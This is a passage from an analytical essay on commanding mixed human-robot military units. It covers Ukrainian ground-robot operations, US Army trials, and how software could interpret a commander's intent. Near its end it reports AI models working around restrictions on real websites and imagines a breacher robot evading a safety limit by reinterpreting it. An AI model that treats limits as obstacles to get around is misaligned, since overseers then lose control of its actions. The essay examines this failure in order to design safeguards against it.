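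The same tools can probably support either style of command. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* cites the French Army's observation that "centralising digital tools" and bureaucracy can paralyse subordinates' initiative, but argues that armies used to delegating can use AI to give juniors more independence. An older French example in *From Tools to Teammates* (Neads, Galbreath and Farrell, 2021) also suggests that an army's culture affects how it uses technology. In 1940 France had tanks that were in many respects better than Germany's, but its officers dismissed fast armoured operations because they doubted that short-service conscripts could carry out an attack. An army whose generals distrust their lieutenants will probably use AI to supervise them, regardless of its doctrine.

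### Leading the people who remain

Robots leave a commander with fewer people to lead, but those people are no easier to lead. Software can take over much of the planning and administration, but leadership depends far more on what soldiers see their officer do. Even the Special Competitive Studies Project's *Reimagining Command and Control* (2024), in which Hinote proposed his command algorithms, describes command as the essential human task in war because it draws on courage, empathy, morality and imagination.

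Officers set an example partly by sharing their soldiers' danger. Sending a robot through a minefield first doesn't weaken that example, since nobody admires an officer who risks lives needlessly. But remote systems also let commanders stay farther back, and Simonetti and Tripodi expect less need for headquarters near the fighting. Soldiers who still have to walk behind the robots will notice that their commanders are no longer with them.

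Commanders also have to know who hasn't slept, who has had bad news from home and who froze the day before. Robots help them look after soldiers by doing some of the most dangerous work, but they also leave fewer soldiers in the unit. If three soldiers and a dozen machines hold a position that once took ten soldiers, each of the three has fewer people to rely on, and one death removes a third of the soldiers. There is little evidence on how well such small groups stay cohesive, and the research Bunker wanted on organising mixed units would need to cover this.

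Discipline works on people because they fear punishment, can feel ashamed and want the respect of the others. A robot has none of these motives, so a faulty one needs an engineer. Robots can also complicate discipline among the soldiers because their sensors record what everyone nearby does. Soldiers will stop taking the initiative if the commander uses the recordings to punish every departure from procedure, but ignoring the recordings after a serious abuse will teach them that the rules don't matter.

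Soldiers may also lose confidence in their own role. Matei and Reed warn that trust and initiative could suffer if soldiers feel AI tools undermine their judgement. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Won't Replace the General* (2025), based partly on interviews with British defence practitioners, expects AI to change military identity as well as command posts. For example, a sergeant who is respected for assessing terrain better than anyone else will need another source of authority if a drone can do it better.

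Armies also have to train new leaders. A lieutenant learns by leading about thirty people, usually with an experienced sergeant to prevent the worst mistakes. Hepworth and colleagues foresee individual soldiers controlling, or even commanding, more of the robots. A private with five robots might make decisions that used to belong to a corporal, without ever having to calm a frightened recruit or discipline a friend. If later promoted to sergeant, that private may have to calm a frightened recruit for the first time in combat.

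## What machines do in mixed units today

Most of the machines in today's units are remotely operated. A person steers them, watches through their cameras and decides when they fire or explode. Units in which each private has five robots are still mostly a forecast. Even in Ukraine, the first country to use ground robots on a large scale, each extra drone generally needs another operator, as Bidochko reports in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (2026).

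### The capture of a dugout in 2025

In summer 2025, Russian soldiers held a fortified dugout in a belt of trees in Ukraine's Kharkiv region. Neighbouring Ukrainian units had attacked it twice and taken losses. Commanders then decided to use robots, according to Charter97 (2025), a news site summarising a Washington Post report. The job went to NC13, a unit of the Third Separate Assault Brigade that specialised in ground robots carrying explosives. NC13 was then part of the drone company of the brigade's 2nd Assault Battalion, according to NV's *Ukrainian brigade stages first-ever successful robot-only offensive*.

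NC13 attacked with FPV drones, which are small aircraft that a pilot steers using an onboard camera, and with four Targan ground robots, each carrying 30 kilograms of explosives. dev.ua's *The world's first robotic assault* gives the fullest account. The first Targan blew up the entrance and forced the Russians to hide inside. The second stopped outside. The survivors wrote on cardboard that they were surrendering and showed it to the cameras, and aerial drones guided two prisoners to the Ukrainian lines. Infantry occupied the area within 15 to 20 minutes without firing a shot.

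Someone watching the video read the cardboard and did not set off the second robot. Shany and Shereshevsky fear that autonomous weapons would lack this kind of restraint. Mykola Zinkevich, callsign "Makar", commands NC13, but dev.ua's account leaves out who directed the pilots that day and where they sat.

In the summer of 2026 the writer Tamar Jacoby spent a night in NC13's command room during a later mission, which she described in Washington Monthly (2026). Five people (a mission commander, three operators and a navigator) ran three explosive robots. They used satellite images to plot a route to a Russian bunker about 50 kilometres away. Each robot had a Starlink satellite connection, so the operators could in principle have worked from New York.

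The three robots moved at a fast walking pace for about five hours. The commander quietly gave directions ("right, left, right, right, straight") and the operators steered with small joysticks. Near the bunker, the lead operator saw something he disliked in a tree line and backed up, which brought his robot close to the others. One Russian drone destroyed two of them, and the blast destroyed the third. The officer in charge of the unit's explosive robots said, "It's only three machines." NC13 reports a success rate of 75 per cent.

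More than five people supported those three robots. Another crew's drone filmed the robots after sunrise, and technicians maintained them. The robots could not have covered 50 kilometres in five hours at walking pace, so somebody must also have released them well forward of the command room.

All the orders Jacoby heard passed between people, and they were about as detailed as orders can be. A captain who directed a platoon leader turn by turn would be practising an extreme form of prescriptive command. Turn-by-turn direction suits a robot because the operator sees little through its camera and the commander can see the aerial picture too.

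### Zelensky's announcement and the 45-day robot

On 13 April 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that for the first time in the war an enemy position "was taken exclusively by unmanned platforms". He said Ukraine had used no infantry and lost nobody. *Ukrainian and Russian Ground Robots Have Already Met in Combat*, from Ukraine's Arms Monitor, reports that it was unclear which operation he meant, since there had been several candidates since the previous summer. The Third Assault Brigade says he meant the dugout.

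If so, the news was nine months old, and "without infantry" needs qualifying. Ukrainian infantry did no fighting, but they entered after the robots had forced the Russians to surrender, as Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots* also reports. Soldiers still had to occupy the trees and guard the prisoners. In The Moscow Times' *Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots* (2026), experts said the statement was mainly a public relations move.

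Ukraine had already attacked without infantry in December 2024, when its Khartiia Brigade sent dozens of ground robots and FPV drones against Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi. The ground robots cleared mines and fired machine guns. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, notes that people operated all the machines manually from a distance. The attack destroyed the positions, but the surviving machines then withdrew, so the 2025 operation may still be the first capture.

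Zelensky also announced that ground robots had carried out more than 22,000 missions in three months, or about 240 a day. Few of these resembled the attack on the dugout. Nearly all the ground robots listed in the President of Ukraine's *In an Address on Arms Makers’ Day* (2026) have transport or evacuation among their jobs. Bidochko reports that in the Third Assault Brigade, about 95 per cent of ground-robot tasks are logistics or evacuation and 2 per cent are combat. If that share held across the army, about 440 of the 22,000 missions would have involved combat. By 20 August the total number of ground-robot missions had passed 100,000.

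NC13 also claims that in late 2025 it used a single robot with a heavy machine gun to hold a stretch of the front for 45 days. ArmyInform's *Our terminator* (2025) reports that the robot's fire suppressed every Russian attempt to break through, while its operators sat in a secure shelter. Jacoby puts the shelter two and a half miles (about four kilometres) behind the line. The Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* reports that the robot needed maintenance and fresh ammunition every 48 hours, which works out to about 22 times over the mission.

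The robot replaced the soldiers who would have sat in the trench, but people still had to watch through its cameras, presumably in shifts, and decide when to shoot. Battery life and ammunition limit such missions, according to Small Wars Journal. The accounts come from the brigade and its parent corps. How impressive the result is depends largely on how often and how hard the Russians attacked.

### The people behind the machines

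Most ground robots depend on an operator with a constant control link, so they do not drastically reduce the number of people an army needs, according to RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026). They do let the operator work at a distance, so the operator survives when the enemy destroys the robot.

Driving a ground robot is harder than it looks. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Jorge Rivero, a former US Marine bomb-disposal technician, describes once spending nearly 40 minutes driving one down a shallow ravine in Afghanistan towards a suspected bomb. None of its four cameras showed clearly what the tracks were about to hit, so he stopped every few metres to switch between them while the rest of his team waited in the open.

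Robots also need mechanics. Rivero reports that Ukrainian brigades have workshops of ten to twelve people in their unmanned systems battalions to repair and modify the machines. One brigade told the manufacturer Tencore that it was losing two to five ground robots a day.

The main benefit of all this work is fewer casualties, though the best-known figure is the upper end of a forecast. Rivero writes that, according to the Ukrainian General Staff, robots have reduced personnel casualties by up to 30 per cent. Bidochko traces a figure of the same size to a 2024 General Staff model of what systematic use *could* achieve in the units that robots support. Ukraine's industry delivered 2,000 ground robots that year and 15,000 the next, so the model came before most of the robots did.

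Software has taken over some of the operator's work, mostly in the air. CSIS reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, because the drone no longer needed constant manual control or a stable link. People still decided what to attack, and Ukrainian companies had barely begun to apply such navigation to ground robots. CSIS concluded that autonomy, meaning a machine pursuing a goal by itself in a complex environment, was not yet present on the battlefield.

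That judgement is now slightly out of date. The Ukrainian company DevDroid has since given its ground robots software that helps operators detect people at longer range, according to the Lowy Institute. In July 2026 an uncrewed boat landed a ground robot on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, where the robot fired a machine gun at targets using an AI-assisted targeting system. Even so, Bidochko finds that most systems called autonomous follow a preset path or avoid simple obstacles, and leave the important decisions to the operator. She also cites an estimate by the head of Ark Robotics, a robot maker, that at most 1 per cent of the systems in combat are truly autonomous.

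### The US Army's trials and its new command

The US Army has far less combat experience with ground robots and has started with one of its most dangerous jobs, the breach, in which combat engineers clear a path through mines and wire under fire so that others can follow. The army assumes that it could lose half of the force assigned to a deliberate breach, according to Sampson (2026), in *The US Army goes into the breach — without soldiers*. In June 2026, engineers of the Oregon National Guard used a heavy drone to carry a live Bangalore torpedo, a tube full of explosives, to a wire obstacle. They took cover, detonated the torpedo and opened a path. Soldiers still flew the drone and set off the charge, so the drone's main effect was to keep the engineers farther from the wire.

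Project Sandhills 2.0, a trial at Fort Bragg in August 2026, applied more kinds of machine to the same problem. *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026) lists autonomous trucks, robotic breaching charges, drone swarms, mine detectors and defences against enemy drones. Soldiers planned the flight routes and operated the small drones. An anti-drone turret needed a person's authorisation to fire, as the C-RAM does. Soldiers and companies used the trial to collect feedback for future equipment.

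The Engineer Autonomous Breaching Capability is the army's programme to buy such machines. In July 2026 the army chose four companies to build prototypes that can breach minefields and complex obstacles under enemy observation and fire. The programme calls for autonomous control beyond the operator's line of sight, which goes further than the Oregon test. The army plans an assessment for early 2027.

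The army is also reorganising. On 1 October 2026, acting Army Secretary Adam Telle ordered the creation of the Futures and Autonomous Systems Command (FASCOM). The day before, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced a separate four-star command for unmanned and autonomous warfare, as Scanlon reports in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026). Telle also wanted a single office to buy the army's priority autonomous systems. FASCOM is the existing Futures and Concepts Command with a new name and a wider job, according to Singsit's *US Army to redesignate Futures Command as FASCOM* (2026). A three-star general will lead it, and one of its first tasks is to build autonomous systems for corps, Lawrence reports in *Three-star will head Army’s new autonomy command* (2026).

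FASCOM is a "command" in the sense of an organisation. Its job is to fit autonomous systems into aviation, armour, artillery, supply and engineer units, but the order does not specify how an officer in one of those units should direct them. The army is creating new formations to test autonomous warfare (Federal News Network, *Army creates new formations to test autonomous warfare*, 2026), and they may answer that question. The army's chief technology officer, Alex Miller, pointed to the Coco delivery robot and said that "surely your Army can figure this out". RAND is less sure, because driving a taxi through London, with its traffic laws and road markings, is already a huge task for software, and a battlefield is at least as complex.

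### The argument about scale

Dave Rowland, a retired US Army colonel, and Brian Hester, a retired command sergeant major, argued in a September 2026 piece for the Modern War Institute that autonomy changes a brigade only at scale. As Oliverio summarises their case, adding a single robotic system does little, but a brigade with enough autonomous systems, doing enough of its missions, can fight differently as a whole.

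Rowland and Hester start from the problem that sensors and long-range weapons now make large formations easy to find and hit. A brigade has traditionally won by concentrating its tanks, infantry and artillery in one place, which has become very dangerous. Rowland and Hester would send autonomous systems ahead of the soldiers to find enemy positions, obstacles and usable routes. Other machines would jam signals, deceive the enemy, shoot down drones or carry supplies across exposed ground.

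Breaching robots make more difference when a unit has several of them. A company with one must keep its engineers close behind in case it fails, so the robot hardly changes the company's plan or its likely losses. A brigade that can lose five robots and still open a lane with the sixth can hold its engineers back. It can also open several lanes at once and send its tanks through whichever one the enemy defends least.

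Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Army Is Building Its Autonomy Enterprise From the Integration Up* describes US units' unmanned systems as still "operating one-to-one, not networked, not under common control", and attributes this to an acquisition system that split ground, air and command systems among separate offices. Seck's *101st soldiers use drones to drop grappling hooks, breach razor wire* (2026) reports one officer's estimate that a brigade in sustained combat needs 1,000 to 1,500 drones a week. The officer wants the army to treat drones like ammunition.

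Ukraine is the best test of the argument, and the evidence there supports the part about scale better than the part about autonomy. The Third Assault Brigade's robots delivered 30 tons of supplies in January 2025 and were delivering 300 tons a month a year later. The brigade reports that robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations of the wounded and the dead. This has changed how the brigade works, because stretcher teams no longer have to cross the most exposed ground, but people mostly steer the robots by hand.

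Remotely controlled fleets may not be able to grow much further, because more machines require more operators. Bidochko therefore expects large fleets to need software that lets one person supervise several machines. The number one person could supervise, and how jamming affects it, depend on the operator's workload and the quality of the communication links.

She also doubts that the Ukrainian results will transfer easily. Ukraine is short of soldiers and fights on a fairly fixed front, where robots can use the same supply routes repeatedly. An American brigade overseas would have to bring its own spare parts, repair teams and communications. Two earlier US Army programmes, Future Combat Systems and the Robotic Combat Vehicle, stalled over cost or survivability.

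Lieutenant General Michael McCurry, who headed the Futures and Concepts Command, seems to reject the larger claim. Technology "speeds decision-making but does not change how we fight", he said in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders*. He was speaking about a new command network, though, so his remark may not apply to a robot that takes an engineer's place in a minefield.

### How leaders' work has changed

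Most of the evidence on leaders comes from Ukrainian officers' accounts. According to Bidochko, officers of the Third Army Corps say ground robots cut paperwork and let junior officers decide how to carry out a commander's intent. They also say robots gave the battle captain, who runs the operations room, a shared live picture. The captain can now coordinate units directly instead of waiting for approval to pass up and down the hierarchy.

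This fits Matei and Reed's expectation that better information will free junior leaders to act on their own. But the shared picture probably comes more from software than from robots. Ukrainian units plan and track their ground, air and sea drones in Delta, a battlefield-management system, and an army could adopt something like it without any ground robots. No one in these accounts has measured how often junior officers now act on their own. Jacoby's night in the command room suggests that this freedom may not extend below a certain level, since a mission commander may choose the route without asking anyone and then direct the operators turn by turn.

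The officer in charge of NC13's explosive robots told Jacoby that a ground mission needs far more preparation than a flight, because the team must anticipate every crater, mine, puddle and abandoned vehicle. The team therefore makes some judgements before the robot leaves that an infantry leader would make on the spot.

Commanders can also accept repeated failure much more easily when they lose machines instead of people. One Ukrainian soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. The enemy destroyed six robots on their way to him, and the seventh brought him back alive after a 64-kilometre mission. No decent commander would have sent a seventh team of people after losing six. The casualty on board the robot is still at risk, however.

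Leaders also have a new incentive, a system called ePoints that verifies completed sorties and awards units points they can exchange for equipment. This rewards units that use their robots well, but it could also tempt a commander to choose a mission that earns more points over a more important one.

In February 2026 the US Army ran a three-week pilot course at Fort Benning for officers and sergeants who will lead formations with ground and aerial robots (Murnin, *Fort Benning trains Army leaders to integrate robotic and autonomous systems*, 2026).

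### Tools more than subordinates

Current practice is closest to centaur command, because people decide and machines execute. But Scharre wanted to combine human judgement with a machine's speed and precision, and most ground robots provide neither. They are useful because they are expendable. Current practice fits equally well with the view that command exists only between humans, since officers command operators, who control the machines. NC13's deputy commander, callsign "Bar", expressed a similar view when he told Jacoby that "only a man can pull the trigger."

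Minotaur teams, in which machines direct people, are hard to find among these robots. In Ukraine's ground-robot units, people do the thinking and use the machines to haul loads. This does not refute Sparrow and Henschke's forecast, which concerns targeting and planning software more than vehicles.

Machines that act as subordinates are nearly as rare. An evacuation near Pokrovsk in March 2026 resembled the one Hepworth and colleagues invented. Commanders judged the route too exposed for an ordinary vehicle, so they sent a Bizon ground robot about 12 kilometres each way to fetch a casualty. The trip took 12 hours. An FPV drone hit the robot, which briefly lost communications, but the soldier survived. The fictional vehicle, however, chose its own detour. Ukrainian developers are still working on the more modest ability to continue or return when the link fails. Someone will have to decide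 in advance which of the two a robot does, and an officer who lets it continue will be delegating in a small way.

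## Whether people and machines can act on the same intent

Acting on intent takes much more than following one rule, such as an officer's advance decision on whether a robot carries on or turns back. *Mission Command on Semi-Automatic* (Hennig, Schwartz and Bailey, 2017) distinguishes "command by intent" from steering a machine or giving it waypoints. In command by intent, the software receives only an objective, such as patrolling and securing an area, and works out the tasks itself.

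People can work from an objective because they already know much of what the commander leaves out. A machine may lack this information, or may have it without any sign that it matters to this mission.

### A lane before dawn

Suppose a commander gives this order to a platoon of combat engineers:

> Open a lane through the minefield east of the orchard by 0430. The purpose is to get the tank company onto the ridge before daylight makes it visible to enemy drones. The method is to approach along the drainage ditch, clear the mines with explosive charges and mark the lane. The end state is that the tanks are through by 0515 and your platoon is in cover on the near side.

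The platoon leader finds two places to cross. The southern one is beside a small road bridge, where the mines are sparse and she could finish by 0410. The northern one is 200 metres away, and she would finish there at 0428. She chooses the northern site because a charge beside the bridge would probably bring it down. Nobody told her to spare the bridge, but on the way forward she passed fuel trucks and ambulances waiting on the road that leads to it. She knows the tanks will need both by mid-morning.

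A robotic breacher with the same job needs a goal state it can check, a ranking for when aims conflict, limits it may never cross, thresholds for reporting back, and a default for when conditions change and none of its permitted options works. A careful staff officer might translate the order like this:

| What the breacher needs | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal state | A lane 4.5 metres wide through the whole minefield, marked on both sides, by 0430 |
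| Ranked priorities | 1. Safety of friendly soldiers; 2. An early finish; 3. Staying hidden; 4. Survival of the breacher |
| Hard limits | Stay inside the marked area; fire no charge until the platoon leader confirms that everyone is in cover |
| Reporting thresholds | Expected finish after 0430; more than two charges needed; any person in the lane |
| Default | Halt, mark the end of the cleared stretch and report |

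The breacher goes to the southern site because both sites meet the deadline and an early finish ranks second. It satisfies every entry in the table but destroys the bridge.

One more hard limit, such as no charge within 100 metres of the bridge, would have prevented this. But someone has to think of the limit in advance, and in the next operation the thing to spare may be a well, or a culvert where the infantry planned to shelter.

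The translation also leaves out the reason for the deadline. If thick fog settles over the ridge, the platoon leader knows she can take more time to clear the mines carefully. If the tanks break down and will be an hour late, she waits to set off her charges, because an explosion would show the enemy where the tanks are going to cross. The breacher has only the time, 0430, so it can't make either adjustment. Designers could tie the deadline to visibility and the tanks' progress, but then the breacher would need a weather forecast and a link to the tank company.

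Even the ranking is harder to write than it looks. Under a strict ranking, the smallest gain on a higher priority outweighs any loss on a lower one, so the breacher would spend an extra half-hour in view of the enemy to finish one minute sooner. Designers can use weights instead and have the software choose the plan with the lowest cost:

> cost = (a × minutes taken) + (b × minutes exposed) + (c × damage to the breacher)

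If a is 3 and b is 1, one minute of delay is as bad as three minutes visible to the enemy. Commanders never have to give a platoon a ratio like that, and many would struggle to name one.

### Formal order languages

Armies first needed orders that software could read for their training simulators. Battle Management Language (BML) lets an officer in a staff exercise command simulated units through the usual headquarters software. It builds on the questions that military orders traditionally answer: who does what, where, when and why. In that form the breacher's order is short:

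> Breacher 1 will open a lane through the minefield east of the orchard by 0430 to let the tank company reach the ridge before daylight.

*Conceptual Requirements for Command and Control Languages* (Tolk, Blais and colleagues, 2009) explains why this is still too imprecise for a machine. "Where" could mean where the unit is or where it acts. A unit that can plan for itself can take "open lane" as a complete task, but a robot without that ability needs the task broken into steps it can execute directly. Prohibitions have to appear as explicit "negative tasks", such as an order not to cross a certain line. Tolk and colleagues also want the language to separate objectives to achieve from objectives to avoid. This distinction matters to software, although people find it trivial. The breacher can finish opening a lane and move on, but it must not destroy the bridge at any point while it still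 has explosives.

Tolk and colleagues propose handling changes of plan with a decision matrix, a table that lists which process the machine should start when a given event interrupts the current one. For example, if a charge fails to explode while the breacher is clearing mines, the breacher might withdraw 50 metres and report. The matrix puts rules that armies usually write as free text into a form that a programmer can check. Like Devitt's advance control directives, it covers only the events that somebody has listed. They also acknowledge that the language cannot control how the receiving system carries out a task, so two makes of breacher could behave differently under the same order.

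The "why" in an order is the part closest to intent. *Formalizing command intent through development of a command and control grammar* argues that a formal grammar based on linguistic principles can express a commander's goals, and that a data model alone cannot. Such a grammar would let the order state its purpose formally. But the breacher could use that purpose only if its planning software also had some model of what might stop tanks from reaching a ridge and what they would need once there.

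Researchers have mostly tested whether systems can exchange orders at all. De Reus and de Krom report that in a 2007 demonstration, eight software systems from five nations worked together on a brigade-level land scenario. That is useful for an alliance, but receiving an order correctly does not show that a simulated company understands the order's purpose.

Researchers at Germany's Fraunhofer institutes later applied the approach to robots. In *Interactive multi-robot command and control with quasi-natural command language*, Remmersmann, Schade and Schlick (2014) developed and evaluated a restricted form of natural language for giving a team of robots high-level orders and adjusting how the robots carry them out. Their software also merges the robots' reports so that the commander doesn't have to read each one. In the version that Remmersmann, Trautwein and colleagues (2016) describe, robots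 can request permission for certain tasks, as the breacher would need to do before firing a charge.

### A language with three verbs

*JSwarm* (Abbass, Petraki and Hunjet, 2022) restricts the language much further. It borrows from Jingulu, an Aboriginal language of Australia's Northern Territory whose only main verbs are *come*, *go* and *do*. These verbs suit software that moves a swarm by attraction and repulsion. *Come* means attraction to a point, *go* means repulsion from one, and *do* means staying put.

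JSwarm has separate sentence forms for behaviour, intent and the state of things. In its running example, the intent that a robotic sheepdog should herd a flock is written `Dog1.Do.Herd.Herd1`. The breacher's equivalent would be something like `Breacher1.Do.Open.Lane1`. This form is unambiguous, but it has no place to state the purpose of the action.

The commander could add a sentence telling the breacher to "go" from the bridge, meaning to keep away from it. But in the sheepdog model, each agent's movement is a weighted sum of all the forces on it, so a strong enough pull towards the southern site would overcome the push from the bridge. Avoiding the bridge would therefore be a preference, and the commander would need some other mechanism to make it a hard limit.

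The evidence for JSwarm is one worked scenario. A dog in a paddock 100 metres square knows exactly where every sheep is. It collects a stray and drives the flock to a corner, announcing each step in JSwarm. A person played the AI to help formulate the example, and Abbass and colleagues left studies with human users for later. They wanted those studies to use a complex scenario, because people watching a simple one would see no need for explanations.

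### Shared ontologies

An ontology, in computing, is a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain and how they relate. An ontology for the breacher might record that vehicles cross bridges, that blast damages structures, and that a supply route fails if any bridge on it fails. Software could then infer that a charge at the southern site may cut a supply route, even though the order never mentions the bridge. This comes closer than anything discussed so far to recovering what the commander wanted but did not say. The software would still need data showing that this route matters this morning, which the platoon leader learned by walking past the trucks.

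*Onto4MAT* (Hepworth, Baxter and Abbass, 2022) offers an ontology for teams of people and AI agents that guide a swarm as a shepherd guides sheep. The ontology is meant to carry information in both directions, so that people can also learn what the machines are representing. Hepworth and colleagues explain that, in the scheme for meaningful human command, mission command determines who decides what, while an ontology like this one specifies how the software records decisions, roles, constraints and justifications.

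*Ontology of Plays for Autonomous Teaming and Collaboration*, by Kasmier, Merrell and colleagues, makes a related proposal for crewed and uncrewed aircraft in the US Army. It defines a "play" as a type of plan that prescribes a pattern of intentional acts. As in sport, everyone on the team knows the play beforehand, so a leader can call it by name. A breaching play could include a standing rule about bridges, so commanders would not have to remember it.

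Ellis, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Architecture for Shared Autonomy in AUV Operations*, gave several language models one simple role each in directing an underwater vehicle, and supplied each with relevant facts from an ontology. The system judged whether the vehicle could do a mission, planned the mission and ran it in simulation, and an operator could take part in planning and execution. One model, GPT-OSS, performed best at judging feasibility, planning and execution, while another, Qwen2.5, was better at recognising the type of mission from the operator's words. The model that best understands a request may therefore not be the best at planning the mission. For the breacher, a feasibility check could reveal before anyone moves that its charges are too short for the minefield, but it would not reveal what the commander wants to keep.

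### Language models as interpreters

Commanders would rather not learn a formal language. Strachan reports in *Team Players* that in January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for an "orchestrator" that turns speech, text or drawings into tasks for several autonomous vehicles. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who heads the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, wants people to use "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". That nearly describes commander's intent, but it leaves out the purpose.

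The software usually starts by sorting the words of a command into fields. *When Large Language Models Meet UAV Projects* (2025) gives the example "Fly over the west side of the bridge and take a photo", which a model splits into an action, a location and a type of mission. Other software then plans the route and moves the aircraft. If smoke hides the west side, a human pilot who knew what the photo was for might take it from the east, but the three fields give the drone no basis for doing so.

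The method works well within its limits. *Next-Generation LLM for UAV* (Yuan, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns a written instruction into a flight path in under three seconds. The system succeeded in more than 97 per cent of medium- and long-range missions across 2,000 pairs of US airports. But airports have fixed names and positions and published procedures, and no enemy is trying to obstruct the approach.

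Results also depend heavily on how much of the work the language model does by itself. In *An LLM-based Framework for Human–Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue*, Ji, Hu and colleagues used a model inside a larger framework to direct a swarm of drones. The framework succeeded 94 per cent of the time, matching experts who controlled the drones by hand, and it reduced the operators' mental load. Systems that relied directly on a language model succeeded 11 per cent of the time. The gap is a good reason both to distrust any claim that a commander can simply talk to a swarm and to take the better-designed systems seriously.

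One way to build such a framework is to write the rules in temporal logic, a formal notation for what must always hold, or must hold at some point. The breacher's rules might read:

> always: if a charge fires, then everyone is in cover
> always: no charge fires within 100 metres of the bridge
> eventually: the lane is open and marked

In the basic form of the logic, "eventually" sets no deadline, so a designer would have to add 0430 separately. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* uses formulas like these to limit what a language model may propose. The model suggests sequences of subtasks that fit the current scene and satisfy the rules, a scheduler assigns them to the machines, and the operator confirms or guides only when certain events occur. The rules hold even if the model misreads a sentence, provided that someone wrote the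 right rules and the sensors measure the distance correctly.

*OrbitTAMP* (2026), which applies language models to spacecraft rendezvous, addresses how the model interprets the operator's command. The prompt instructs the model to extract only the intent that the operator has stated, sort it into priorities and hard constraints, and leave everything else blank rather than fill in the rest of the mission on the operator's behalf. If a later check fails, the software reports the failure to the model and has it try again with the original command still available.

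Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Corbett of the Army Cyber Institute, writing for the Modern War Institute, suggests starting with the list of key tasks, the easiest part of the commander's intent to encode. In his imagined example, reconnaissance drones that lose contact with their operators fall back on key tasks loaded before launch, search a series of areas for listed enemy equipment, and return to report. He says that the techniques exist but no military system yet combines them, and that little research exists on extracting tasks from military statements of intent.

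His proposal is practical, but much more modest than its name suggests. Key tasks are the part of the intent that most resembles a plan. Subordinates need to know the purpose when a key task becomes impossible or pointless. The drones in his example would keep searching the listed areas after there was no longer a reason to.

### The back-brief, and how well people do

The platoon leader would normally brief her plan back to the commander before setting out. McDowell and colleagues count repetition and restating ideas among the habits that keep a human headquarters working towards one goal, and they warn that new technology often replaces these habits. The back-brief is at risk because it looks slow and redundant to anyone designing for speed.

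It is also a weaker check than armies tend to assume. Shattuck, in *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence*, tested four US Army battalions. Each battalion commander wrote an order, including a statement of intent, for a defence and possible counterattack. Four company commanders in each battalion then spent a week writing their own orders and briefed them back to the battalion commander. The company commanders then faced two unexpected situations. In one, the company could not complete its mission but could still serve the battalion's larger aim. In the other, the company had finished easily and had to decide what to do next. Shattuck compared each company commander's decisions with what the battalion commander had expected.

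The battalion commanders judged that the responses matched their intent in 17 of 32 cases, or 53 per cent. Three of the 17 matched by luck, because the company commander had misread the situation. In three more, the decision differed substantially, but the battalion commander accepted it as broadly right. That leaves 11 real matches, or 34 per cent. Company commanders who had served under the same superior for many months showed no clear advantage over those who had just arrived.

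The successful officers first worked out where friendly and enemy forces were, then went back to the written intent and recognised that they had to coordinate with their neighbours. Some of the others stuck to their assigned mission even when an event nearby threatened the battalion's goal. Some battalion and company commanders disagreed about the meaning of terms such as "delay". Sixteen officers are a small sample, and they were responding to written reports, not fighting. But all of them had briefed their plans back, and most failed Shattuck's stricter test. A back-brief checks whether the subordinate understands the plan, but the intent matters most after the plan has failed, when the subordinate must apply it to a situation that neither the subordinate nor the commander foresaw.

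A machine's back-brief has an additional weakness, since the software that paraphrases the order may not be the software that plans the mission. The platoon leader's words are some evidence of what she will do because the same person is speaking and acting. The breacher should therefore produce its back-brief from the plan it is about to execute, not from the commander's sentence. It could show on a map the route, the place and size of each charge, and the area the blast will affect. The commander would then see that the blast area touches the bridge. JSwarm's narrow vocabulary is an advantage here because each sentence corresponds directly to a movement, so a report in that language describes what the machine is computing.

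The commander should also ask what the breacher would do if the first charge failed or the tanks were late. Shattuck's method would suit machines well. Testers would give a machine the order, introduce an unexpected event, and compare its response with what the commander wanted. The language-model experiments above mainly measure success at a stated task. A machine whose responses matched its commander's intent in half of these tests would do about as well as the company commanders did on the generous count.

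### Failures of interpretation

The breacher destroyed the bridge because it followed its order literally. Software can also fail by guessing what an order means. If the commander remembers the bridge and adds, "Keep the bridge usable," a language model might infer that the tanks will cross it, and so open a lane to it even though it is too weak for a tank. Strachan warns that language models tend to fill gaps and make assumptions, and that small differences in phrasing could change what a machine does.

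The remedies for these two failures conflict. OrbitTAMP's rule against completing the mission reduces guessing, but a breacher that followed it would never infer that an unmentioned bridge mattered. A model allowed to make such inferences would sometimes get them wrong. The best compromise is to let the model use its general knowledge to ask questions. Before the breacher moves, the model could warn the commander that a charge at the southern site may damage the bridge and ask whether that is acceptable. This takes a few seconds, and a good lieutenant would do the same if she were unsure. Too many questions would bring back the constant supervision that command by intent was meant to end, so designers would have to limit them to consequences that are serious and hard to reverse.

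A machine may also cross a limit that it has interpreted correctly. Suppose the breacher is at the northern site, with the 100-metre rule in force, and its charge fails at 0415. It can then finish by 0430 only by firing a charge near the bridge. It should stop, mark the cleared stretch and report. Software trained to complete tasks may instead try to get around the rule, for instance by measuring the 100 metres from the far end of the bridge.

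In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. The incidents show that a capable model may treat a restriction as an obstacle to its goal, which would be dangerous in a machine that carries explosives. However, they involved general-purpose models working on websites, so they don't show how often a robot built and certified for breaching would behave this way.

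It is also uncomfortably close to the behaviour Hepworth and colleagues admire in their evacuation vehicle, which exceeded its 5 per cent limit to save time. Each limit therefore needs a label that tells the machine whether it may exceed it, and enforcement of the strict limits should not depend on the language model. A separate lock on the firing circuit could check the breacher's position and the platoon leader's confirmation, and block firing without both.

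### One order or two

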